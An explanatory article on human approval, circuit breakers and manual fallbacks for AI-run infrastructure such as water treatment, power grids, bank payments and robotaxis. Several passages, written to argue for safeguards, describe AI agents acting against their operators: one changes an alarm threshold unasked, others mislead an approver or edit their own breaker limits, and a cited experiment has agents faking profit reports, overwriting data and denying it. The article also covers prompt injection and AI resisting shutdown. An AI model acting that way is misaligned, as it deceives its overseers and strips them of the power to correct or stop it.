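# Human control and non-digital fallbacks as safeguards against failures of AI-automated systems

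## What human control, fallbacks and circuit breakers are

Human control, fallbacks and circuit breakers are safeguards for processes that AI systems run or help to run, such as treating drinking water, clearing payments or balancing a power grid. Human control means that a person can approve, correct or stop what the system does. A fallback is another way to deliver the same service when the system is unavailable. A circuit breaker interrupts a process that crosses a set limit, either by cutting power or by applying a rule that halts activity.

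People disagree about how much of these safeguards to keep as AI takes over more work. Some want a person to make the final decision, and want to keep manual and non-digital methods. Others reply that human review is often a formality, that manual work is slow and people forget how to do it, and that a ban on full automation is expensive and leads to deaths. A third group accepts automation but wants independent backups that are planned in advance and practised.

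### One water plant, four arrangements

A hypothetical utility draws water from a river, disinfects it with chlorine and pumps it to a town. The chlorine dose must be high enough to kill germs but low enough for people to drink the water, and the pump pressure must be high enough to supply the top floors without bursting old pipes. An AI system calculates both settings from sensor readings. One night a storm muddies the river, the mud uses up chlorine, and the dose the system calculates rises from the usual 1.6 milligrams per litre to 2.4 (the figures are invented). What happens next depends on how the utility has set up its safeguards.

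1. Advice only: the number appears on a screen. An operator reads it, perhaps runs a lab test, and turns the dose up by hand, or doesn't. The software has no connection to the dosing pump.
2. Human in the loop: the software can command the pump, but the command waits for an operator's approval. If nobody answers, the dose stays at 1.6.
3. Human on the loop: the dose goes up at once, while an operator watches and can override it. If nobody answers, the dose stays at 2.4.
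4. End-to-end automation: the dose goes up, and no person decides anything between the sensor reading and the water in the pipe. Someone may read the log next week.

The difference between a human "in" the loop and one "on" the loop is therefore what the plant does when the operator does not respond. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, also treat this as the crucial distinction. For them, an override is something a supervisor may use, while an approval is part of the decision itself. They also describe a mode called human in command, in which people set the goals, limits and escalation rules and the AI works within them. They recommend this mode for crises and disaster recovery.

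The example is close to a real treatment plant in Hwaseong, where K-water, South Korea's state water company, uses software to set the chemical doses. Shin (2025) describes in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* how the software reads the temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity of the incoming water, sorts the water into one of ten types, then predicts and injects the right dose. It repeats its analysis every one to five minutes. K-water says an operator working from lab tests and a reference table takes more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change.

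That pace makes it hard to keep a human in the loop. A new value every one to five minutes would mean 288 to 1,440 approvals a day for a single setting, and an operator could easily develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. One way to reduce the load is to require approval only where it matters most. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) describes a design for Jordan's water network in which an AI agent (a system that takes actions through software tools, often in many steps) can close valves, change pump speeds and isolate a zone. Decisions below a confidence threshold don't run automatically, and critical functions need an operator's approval. The design would be introduced in phases, from alerts, to recommendations that need approval, to autonomous control under human oversight.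 A single plant can therefore use several arrangements at once, and can gradually move from one to the next over a few years.

Shin calls the dosing at Hwaseong autonomous. A summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in the injection rates as minimal, yet lists 25 employees working two shifts in teams of four. A human is on the loop if one of the four is watching the dose and can change it, but if all four are busy elsewhere, the dosing is end-to-end automation even with people in the building. The staffing figures don't show which arrangement Hwaseong uses.

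### What each safeguard does

Suppose that mud has fouled a sensor and the system's output is 24 milligrams per litre instead of 2.4.

With a human in the loop, the operator sees an absurd dose and refuses it before it affects the water. Approval is the only one of these safeguards that acts before the event, and it depends on the operator being awake, checking the number, and knowing what a normal dose looks like.

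A circuit breaker needs none of that. A relay on the dosing pump that trips at, say, 4 milligrams per litre will trip at any hour, whatever the cause. But it acts only after the dose has passed the limit, and it doesn't detect a wrong dose on the permitted side. A dose of 0.5 on the night of the storm would leave germs alive without tripping an upper limit, so a plant needs a lower limit as well. The Wisconsin Administrative Code lists alarms for chemical feed both over and under the desired range. The Illinois General Assembly's *Section 604.125 Automatic Equipment* allows equipment to shut down a treatment process automatically, provided that people restart it by hand. Plants that treat only groundwater, in processes not exposed to contamination, may also start up automatically. Manual restart prevents a machine from repeatedly tripping and restarting itself with the fault still in place.

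Unlike a circuit breaker, a kill switch is triggered by an order from a person or an authority. It shuts down an AI system, or the computers the system runs on, and can act at several points between the software and the power supply.

Once a circuit breaker has stopped the dosing to prevent an overdose, the plant needs a fallback to keep supplying the town with water. An operator sets a fixed dose by hand and works the valves, and the plant runs in degraded mode, a planned way of operating at reduced capacity. Crews in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, switched to a manual backup after hackers idled a station that regulated water pressure for two towns, according to the Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Agency Warns that Water Utilities Are Vulnerable to Hackers* (2023).

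A fallback can be digital or non-digital. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies, advises operators to have mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. Traditional automation keeps working if the AI model fails, but it still runs on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, so an attack on those computers can disable it together with the AI. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables both a system and its backup. A non-digital fallback, such as a hand-operated valve, needs no computer or network, but it does need someone who remembers how to use it.

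### Safe state: the lift and the aircraft

A circuit breaker is useful only if it leaves the system in what engineers call a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system does no further harm. A lift can stop safely almost anywhere in its shaft, because the brake clamps when the power is cut, leaving the passengers stuck but unhurt. An aircraft at cruising height has to land to reach a safe state, which takes perhaps half an hour of continuous control, so a device that simply switched off the controls would cause an accident. Aircraft designers therefore have to provide duplicate controls and a crew who can fly.

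A water plant falls between the two, and the danger depends on what stops. If only the chlorine pump stops, untreated water keeps flowing to the taps. If everything stops, no untreated water leaves the plant, but the pressure in the pipes begins to fall. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) warns that pressure loss could let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Stored water gives workers time to respond. When attackers disrupted the well that fills the water tower in Braham, Minnesota, in July 2026, workers isolated the system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in 90 minutes. The tower usually holds two days' supply, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026), and nobody lost service. Braham's plant therefore had a safe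 state, but only for as long as the stored water lasted.

### How an AI-automated system can fail

The most ordinary failures are simple errors, such as a sensor misreading or a model becoming less accurate as the plant changes. *WaterAdmin* (2026), a study of AI agents for running pumps and valves, warns that agents built on language models may generate actions that are physically impossible or break operating limits. Its design limits these agents to producing targets, such as demand forecasts, and pairs them with a separate optimiser. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for physical plant.

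Unfamiliar conditions are harder to spot, because every component may be working. K-water built its models on one to three years of data and sorts water into ten types. If a chemical spill produced water unlike any of the ten, the system would ordinarily still assign it to the nearest type and give it that type's dose. Sharma and Pursiainen note that under novel conditions automated systems may fail to act, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. They think people are vulnerable too, since stress and overload narrow attention in a crisis.

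Cyberattacks are another threat. From 27 July 2026, water utilities in at least seven American states reported to the FBI that intruders had reached their programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. The intruders changed passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor their equipment and in some cases could not control it. The attacks caused flooding and loss of pressure, and CISA (2026) also reported boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. These attacks targeted ordinary controllers, but AI gives attackers additional ways in, such as prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in material that the model reads.

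The AI can also become unavailable because its cloud provider or power supply fails. Some industrial devices now come with AI that may need an internet connection to work, and CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to ask vendors whether a product can run on the premises. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing* that AI helps to manage the grid, while AI's data centres need the grid for power. A blackout could therefore disable an AI tool that engineers wanted to use to restore power.

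Automated systems can fail through interaction even when each one works as intended. K-water's software schedules its filters partly by the hourly electricity price. In a hypothetical case, a few hundred plants move their pumping to the same cheap hour, a grid system responds by raising the price, and the pumps all move again. Safety researchers have long described this pattern as "normal accidents", in which small disturbances spread through tightly connected parts until the whole system goes down.

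Last, an AI may act against its operators' wishes. Suppose that an agent with a target for energy costs finds that a low-pressure alarm keeps triggering expensive pumping, so it changes the alarm's threshold without asking its operators, who would have refused. Bochman's *AI Guardrails #1* raises a different danger for water utilities, that of systems that cause harm through authorised access while working exactly as instructed, because the instructions are at fault. An agent acting against its operators' wishes might undermine the safeguards themselves, for example by describing a dose misleadingly to the person approving it or editing the limit at which a software breaker trips. That is a reason to put the breaker where the software can't reach it. The EU's AI Act, as Sharma and Pursiainen summarise it, calls where relevant for built-in constraints that a high-risk system cannot override.

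| Failure | A person's approval | Circuit breaker | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Prevents harm if the reviewer notices | Stops it once a limit is crossed | Carries the service after the stop |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Helps if the person understands the situation better than the model | Helps only if a limit is crossed | Lets people work from their own tests |
| Cyberattack | Little use if the intruder bypasses the approval step | Works if the intruder can't alter it | Main safeguard, if it shares no network |
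| Loss of cloud or power | No use: there is nothing to approve | Can bring the plant to a safe state | Main safeguard, if it needs neither |
| Interaction between systems | Weak: each action looks reasonable alone | Main safeguard: breaks the spiral | Carries the service during the halt |
| AI acting against operators' wishes | Works only if the AI's account of the action is honest | Works if the AI can't reach it | Lets operators switch the AI off and keep the service |

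The fallback helps in every row because it doesn't depend on why the system failed. But it doesn't prevent the failure, and bad water may already be in the pipes by the time anyone turns to it.

### How far AI has entered critical infrastructure

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed in 2024 that infrastructure operators had used AI for prediction and anomaly detection for many years, while generative models and agents were new. Much of the AI that American power companies use is still of the older, advisory kind. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported that utilities use AI to rank maintenance jobs and forecast demand, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider deployment. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did or why. This is a problem for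 human control even where the AI only advises, because an operator can hardly check a recommendation if nobody can trace how it was produced.

Pendleton and colleagues see reliance deepening all the same. They describe AI as becoming essential to the energy grid, transport safety and communications networks, and they expect it to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that industrial adoption is outrunning security monitoring. (Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells such security.)

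*Water Utilities Aren't Just Adopting AI*, by the pump maker Xylem, cites a Bluefield Research count of 107 AI initiatives led by water utilities in 2025, across five regions of the world. An "initiative" may be anything from a chatbot to a valve controller, so the count is a poor guide to how many plants have handed control to software. At Hwaseong, software controls all eight treatment processes, from the inlet valves to the final filters, according to Aquatech's *K-water teams up with OpenAI for water management*. Shin listed 43 plants in K-water's expansion programme, and Aquatech says expansion to more than 40 further sites is under way. The City of Busan plans autonomous operation at a rebuilt plant due for completion in 2029.

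Published accounts of the gains at Hwaseong agree on a 10% cut in power use but differ on most other gains. Aquatech's article reports a 19% cut in chemical use and a 42% gain in labour efficiency, while Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a profile from an infrastructure certification scheme, reports 14% and 78%. The profile also lists as a strength that the system "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises" when heavy rain muddies the water. Sharma and Pursiainen would keep people in command during such crises if the system's designers had not foreseen them.

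## The case for keeping people in charge and non-digital means in place

Supporters of a precautionary approach would see Hwaseong's independence from manual intervention as a weakness. They want people to keep the power to decide and the ability to do the work themselves, even where a machine usually does it better, because nobody can yet predict with confidence how the machine will fail. Their proposals range from banning certain kinds of AI to requiring a clearly marked off-switch on an oven.

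Five arguments support the position. They rest on different premises, so a reader can reject one and keep the others.

### Failures that repeat everywhere at once

People make mistakes constantly, but mostly at different times and in different ways. Thousands of organisations, on the other hand, can run copies of a single AI model. The argument runs as follows:

1. Copies of a model make similar mistakes when they receive similar inputs.
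2. If many organisations depend on one model, a single fault can hit all of them together.
3. Organisations often recover from a failure with help from others that are still working.
4. So each of them needs a way to work that doesn't depend on the shared model.

Suppose a hundred towns treat their own water, and each town's operator sets a dangerous dose one night in 1,000. On average, this happens in one town every ten nights, and its neighbours can send tankers. If all hundred towns used the same model, and it made the error just as often but in every town at once, the average number of dangerous doses would stay the same. But they would all occur on the same night, about once every 2.7 years, and no town would have a neighbour that could help. A model ten times as reliable would cut the total harm by 90%, but it would still set a dangerous dose in all hundred towns at once about every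 27 years.

Many users can also lose access to a model at once even when the model has no fault. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July.

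The most doubtful step in the argument is the assumption that a safeguard independent of the shared model must be non-digital. A town could protect itself with another company's model, or with the traditional automation it had before. Human errors aren't fully independent either, since a misprint in a standard dosing table would mislead every operator who used it. The argument therefore supports variety more strongly than it supports hand-operated valves and paper. Non-digital methods offer extra protection only when something disables computers in general, such as a long power cut or an attack on a type of controller that everybody uses.

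### Mistakes that nobody can take back

Any decision-maker is sometimes wrong, and some mistakes can't be undone. A person therefore has to check decisions that risk such mistakes before the system acts on them. This check matters more when the system acts quickly. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Stopping the agent at that point doesn't reverse the trades, and stopping an agent that has sent messages or changed records doesn't undo those actions either.

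Physical damage can also persist after an AI agent is stopped. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants need days to recover after someone halts the agent. A country can lose that much capacity at once. In early September 2026, a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination, with no AI involved.

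The physicist Anthony Aguirre applies similar reasoning to AI development as a whole in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He argues that if humanity waits until it can safely build AI that surpasses people, almost everyone will still get the benefits later, while a mistake made by rushing could be permanent.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", which is permanent for anyone who dies during the wait. A patient could likewise die while a hospital holds an urgent treatment until a doctor approves it. The reversibility argument is strongest where a delay does little harm, as with deleting an archive, and in an emergency it can favor acting immediately.

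### Dependence and the off-switch

An operator who can't run a service without AI may find that the off-switch is useless in practice:

1. Switching off the AI stops the service, unless people can run it some other way.
2. People lose the ability to run it some other way if they never practise.
3. Nobody responsible for a hospital or a water supply will stop it for long.
4. So an operator who has let the ability lapse can't switch the AI off for long, whatever the rules permit.

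People may begin to lose a skill before machines take over the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms and workers to invest less in a skill as soon as its automation looks likely. Fewer people then have the skill, which makes the automation more necessary.

The premise that nobody will stop the service for long is the weakest, because what counts as "long" varies so much. In Braham the stored water easily outlasted the stoppage. Anthropic's customers went without a model for almost three weeks, and Anthropic argued that other public models had comparable capabilities. An off-switch is usable for as long as stocks or substitutes last. An operator therefore has to compare how long the service can pause with how long people would need to restart it without the AI. A hospital ward is in trouble if it can pause for only ten minutes but its staff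 need a day to adjust to working without the AI.

### Someone who could have decided otherwise

A court can punish a driver for running a red light because the driver could have braked. If the brakes failed without warning, the court looks for someone else to hold responsible, perhaps the garage or the manufacturer. Supporters of human control worry that with AI, there may be no one responsible. An AI system can't go to prison or pay damages, so if no person could have changed its decision, the victim has no one to hold to account. Supporters therefore argue that serious decisions need a person with real power to refuse.

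Perez compares this with Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. People had planned the cheating, so prosecutors could charge them. The company paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, and two employees received prison sentences of 40 and 84 months. An AI agent might work out how to cheat by itself, without any person having planned it.

Anyone who accepts this argument should object to token reviewers as well as to having no reviewer. Perez borrows the term "liability sponge" for a worker who takes the blame for a machine without controlling it. A clerk who approves a thousand automated decisions a day could in theory refuse any of them but has no time to do so, and blaming the clerk protects whoever designed the job.

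The most doubtful premise is that the responsible person must be present when the decision is made. The executive who bought the system could also have decided otherwise, and the law could make the company pay for any harm regardless of fault. That would provide compensation, but it would do little for someone wrongly refused parole, who mainly wants to make their case to a person who can change the outcome.

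### Gradual disempowerment

One operator's dependence on AI matters less if others can still do the work. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a whole society could become dependent. They describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, without any sudden leap in AI or coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

In their view, institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need human labour and thought to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for more than a century. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and companies would have less reason to make what people want.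 A state that relied on taxes from AI profits would likewise have less reason to represent its citizens.

Competition would speed up this change. A firm that insists on strict human oversight is slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, and may eventually go out of business. Kulveit and colleagues also think that when people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to keep in others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on influencing the politicians and the public who might have protected those workers. GDP could rise throughout, which would make the change easy to miss. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but direct less and less of the economy. In the severe version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs and extinction becomes plausible. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a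 concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of influence.

The premise I would press hardest, if one had to choose, is that institutions look after people largely because they need their work.

Many states pay pensions to people who will never work again, and care for people who never could. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote, and that other people's labour pays for the pensions. They say the importance of this dependence on people is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence", which also makes their claim hard to test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they also share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Strikes or elections might interrupt it if they happened while people still had enough power for them to have an effect.

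If human oversight puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, as the theory holds, a careful bank can't keep it up alone, and only a rule that also binds its rivals would help. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even close oversight would work, because AI labour may become too fast, large-scale and complex for people to follow.

### Proposals from researchers and the British government

Aguirre would go furthest, keeping AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and capable off limits, "at least for a while", and having companies build what Aguirre calls Tool AI instead. People would remain closely involved in what these tools do and wouldn't delegate key decisions to them. Where a tool did act by itself, its makers would have to state the probability of a failure and justify that number. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut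 the program down, though that proof wouldn't settle who would run a service such as a waterworks after the shutdown.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI agents by how much control the user gives up. At the highest level, fully autonomous agents write and run their own code without human limits. The paper finds that the risks to people grow with each level, and so argues against developing agents at the highest one.

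*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that advanced AI exists and examines how society could adjust to it. One of its examples is a loss of control to AI decision-makers. Each institution hands over decisions because AI looks cheaper or better, without intending harm. The work then becomes so hard for people to check that they rely on AI auditors as well. Eventually AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale, and some of them are much worse than a person's would have been, even if the average is better.

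Society could intervene at three points. Regulators could limit automation in high-stakes work until a system has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials for new medicines. If institutions use such systems anyway, the law could require human approval and audits before anyone acts on a decision. If harm has already occurred, an agency could remove an AI from a critical role, as antitrust agencies undo harmful corporate decisions. Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and make no claim about their merits or how likely the threat is. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a summary by one of the paper's authors, draws a parallel with road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving all helped. The comparison is encouraging, but it also implies decades of deaths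 before the adjustment.

The medicine-style trial would end once a system had passed. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, set no such end point on 30 November 2026, when he told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their November summit. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

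- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The phrase "step in" describes a human on the loop, and none of the four guardrails mentions manual operation or any other fallback. Burnham's domestic plans come a little closer to addressing fallbacks, with a bill that tightens cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water.

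Burnham relies on advice from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute thinks, though it is not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. President Trump has dismissed international guardrails, so the United States, home to Anthropic and OpenAI, may not join the compact.

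### Perez's safeguards for when a stop fails

Perez expects that some attempts to stop an AI system will fail, having found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm. The proposed safeguards would limit the damage in such cases.

One is a clearly marked manual control that starts a safe stop, which the law would require providers to fit to physical equipment run by an AI agent. Anyone present could use it without a password or technical knowledge. Perez's example is a connected oven that overheats while the only person at home is a child with no account. The control would help only with dangers that someone on the spot can interrupt, and only if that person uses it. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a Boston-area station, and riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later.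 The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference, but they show that a button alone may not be enough.

Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going during an AI-related interruption. A hospital would have to be able to triage patients, and a bank to authorise payments. Each sector would have its own minimum, well short of normal service. For the river plant in the earlier example, the minimum might be a fixed chlorine dose and enough pressure to keep groundwater out of the pipes. Perez finds that existing continuity rules cover emergencies and recovery, but none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. Organisations could also meet the proposed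 requirement with older software, so it wouldn't necessarily lead to paper and hand-operated valves.

Under Perez's proposal, the law would require a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect when the potential harm justifies it, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, or a computer would keep a deleted file recoverable, giving an authorised person time to intervene.

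The remaining safeguard is to keep essential records where the agent can't reach them. Institutions would hold offline copies and test whether they can restore them. Individuals would have a right to a "vault" for copies of their medical and financial records. Perez cites an experiment in which AI agents acting as financial staff, under threat of dismissal, faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and then denied it. An offline copy would expose the fraud only if it was made before the data was overwritten, so institutions need to keep older copies as well as recent ones.

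### One delayed bank transfer

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. At 4 p.m. on a Friday, the agent reads an email that appears to come from a timber supplier and gives new bank details. It instructs the bank to send £180,000 to the new account. If nothing delays the payment, the money arrives within seconds, and by 4.05 the fraudster has moved it on. The finance manager notices at 5.30 and cuts off the agent's access to the bank, which prevents further payments but doesn't recover the £180,000.

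Now suppose that the bank must hold any transfer above £10,000 to a new account for 24 hours:

1. At 4 p.m. the bank sets the £180,000 aside, so that the agent can't spend it twice, but doesn't send it.
2. The bank texts the finance manager on a number that the agent can't change.
3. At 5.30 the manager rings the supplier, using the phone number on an old paper invoice, and learns that its bank details haven't changed.
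4. The manager cancels the transfer, and the bank releases the money back to the firm.

If the manager ignores the text, the bank sends the money at 4 p.m. on Saturday. The delay puts a human on the loop, with a day to react. The bank would put a human in the loop if it cancelled every transfer that nobody confirmed. That would protect the firm better but leave some honest suppliers unpaid.

At 5% annual interest, holding £180,000 for a day costs about £25. The delay saves more than this interest if more than one in 7,300 such transfers is fraudulent, or one in 3,650 if managers catch only half of the frauds. But a family may also lose a house because the deposit came a day late, and Perez allows exceptions for such cases. The agent mustn't be able to grant the exception itself, or the fraudster will just write that the payment is urgent. The bank also has to add up payments to the same account,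 because otherwise the agent could avoid the delay by sending eighteen transfers of £10,000.

### Will anyone order a shutdown?

Shutting down the networks or power stations that a dangerous AI depends on could itself kill people. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that leaders are more likely to order such a shutdown if they know that society can survive it. Backup power and stocks of food and medicine would therefore reduce the danger from AI, even though they don't affect the AI.

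Suppose officials fear that an AI system out of human control will kill a million people, and they can stop it by cutting a region's power for two weeks. If the power cut would kill 200,000 people, it saves lives on average only if the officials are at least 20% sure that the threat is real. If emergency supplies would reduce those deaths to 20,000, the officials need to be only 2% sure, so they can act much earlier. But if they act when they are only 2% sure, there is a 98% chance of a false alarm.

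Gruetzemacher limits the argument to AI systems that deliberately resist control. For accidental failures, the framework relies mostly on automatic circuit breakers, which don't wait for a leader's decision. Preparation might also deter a resisting system, since an AI planning a takeover would have to consider that leaders were willing to order a shutdown. This assumes that the AI weighs its chances and has something to lose by failing. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a system about to be replaced might take large risks anyway.

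Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to begin, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, although no state has acted on their findings. Power is harder, and losing natural gas could be especially dangerous in a cold country in winter.

This argument assumes that leaders would hesitate because they feared the damage from a shutdown, which is doubtful. They might hesitate just as long because they didn't believe the warning or expected to be blamed if it proved false, and stockpiles would solve neither problem. Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover how to detect and verify an incident, yet it calls for extremely high confidence before anyone shuts down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, and acknowledges that such confidence may not come quickly.

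## The case for full automation where machines do better

Some people would remove human decisions from any task that a machine measurably does better. They argue that requiring a person's approval slows the process and may make the result worse. If a machine causes fewer deaths than the workers it would replace, they say, anyone who insists on keeping the workers in charge has to justify the extra deaths.

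### Faults that won't wait for approval

Power grids have relied on automatic action for decades. If lightning short-circuits a high-voltage line, a protective relay detects the fault by measuring the line's current and voltage, then trips a circuit breaker. The table compares this with an imaginary grid where the relay needs an operator's permission. The timings are round figures typical of a European transmission line.

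| Milliseconds after the strike | Automatic relay | Relay that needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Short circuit begins | Short circuit begins |
| 20 | Relay signals the breaker | Relay sends a request to the control room |
| 80 | Breaker has cut the current | Current still flows |
| 400 | Air around the line cools | Backup relays disconnect neighbouring lines |
| 1,000 | Breaker reconnects the line | Operator notices the alarm |
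| 10,000 | Normal service | Operator approves |

The approval takes 125 times as long as the automatic cut and comes too late to help, because the backup relays have already disconnected more of the grid than necessary. If those relays had also needed approval, nearby generators would probably have fallen out of step with the rest of the grid.

Attacks on computer networks can also spread too fast for people to stop. When the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread in January 2003, the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. If a security analyst had taken one minute to read an alert and approve a block, one infected machine would have become about 130. Software that blocks suspicious traffic automatically can act before the first doubling.

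The main reply is that a relay carries out a decision people made earlier. Engineers choose the conditions under which it trips and can test the settings for months before lightning strikes. An ordinary relay follows a fixed rule and contains no AI, so speed is a good reason for automatic action but a much weaker one for replacing the fixed rule with a trained model. An advocate of AI could answer that fixed rules also fail. In August 2003 a relay in Ohio disconnected a heavily loaded line as if it had short-circuited, setting off a cascade that cut power to about 50 million people. A model with data from the whole grid might have left the line connected.

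Many grid decisions also allow more time than a short circuit does. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe a "last time to decide", the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. An overloaded line heats up and sags until it disconnects automatically. If the line will disconnect in 20 minutes, and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output, the operator has 8 minutes to decide. Grid engineers now use this time to look for a solution by hand and test it in a simulation. An AI assistant could suggest solutions and still leave time for a person to approve one.

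### Waymo's crash record

The argument for driverless cars rests mainly on how seldom they crash. By the end of June 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It publishes this comparison, in crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
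|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Over the whole distance, Waymo had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, while average human drivers would be expected to have about 58. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the benchmark for injuries because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those rows may slightly understate its lead. The comparison leaves out freeways and doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The human average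 also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars keep to roads mapped in advance.

Waymo hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. The US averages a little over one road death per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, which is too few to tell a real difference from luck.

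An independent study also finds that Waymo's cars crash less. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a road-safety institute that American insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It excludes minor incidents that a person probably wouldn't have reported to the police, which leaves 64 crashes. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars crashed 4% more often, though the sample there was small. The institute's president, David Harkey, called driverless cars safer "on a limited scale" and said the federal data weren't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash.

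Nobody approves Waymo's driving decisions, but in a confusing situation the software can request information from a remote worker, and it can reject the advice it gets. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these workers were on duty in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. They don't monitor the cars continuously. A team based in the United States deals with emergency services and the aftermath of crashes. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven driverless-vehicle companies, described the remote workers' role as "important and little-understood". The crash figures are for cars that have this support, so they don't measure how the cars would perform without it.

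### One fault in every car

Waymo's cars share software, so they also share its faults. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars after some had driven into closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, said that all the recalled cars had the fault, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, so it doesn't show how dangerous the freeway fault was.

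Shared software also lets a company repair every car at once, which is much faster than retraining every human driver. This advantage depends on the repair working. Waymo reported that by 17 November 2025 it had fully installed a fix for cars that drove past stopped school buses. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that fix a year later, and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the reported incidents came after the installation date. Waymo reported no collisions.

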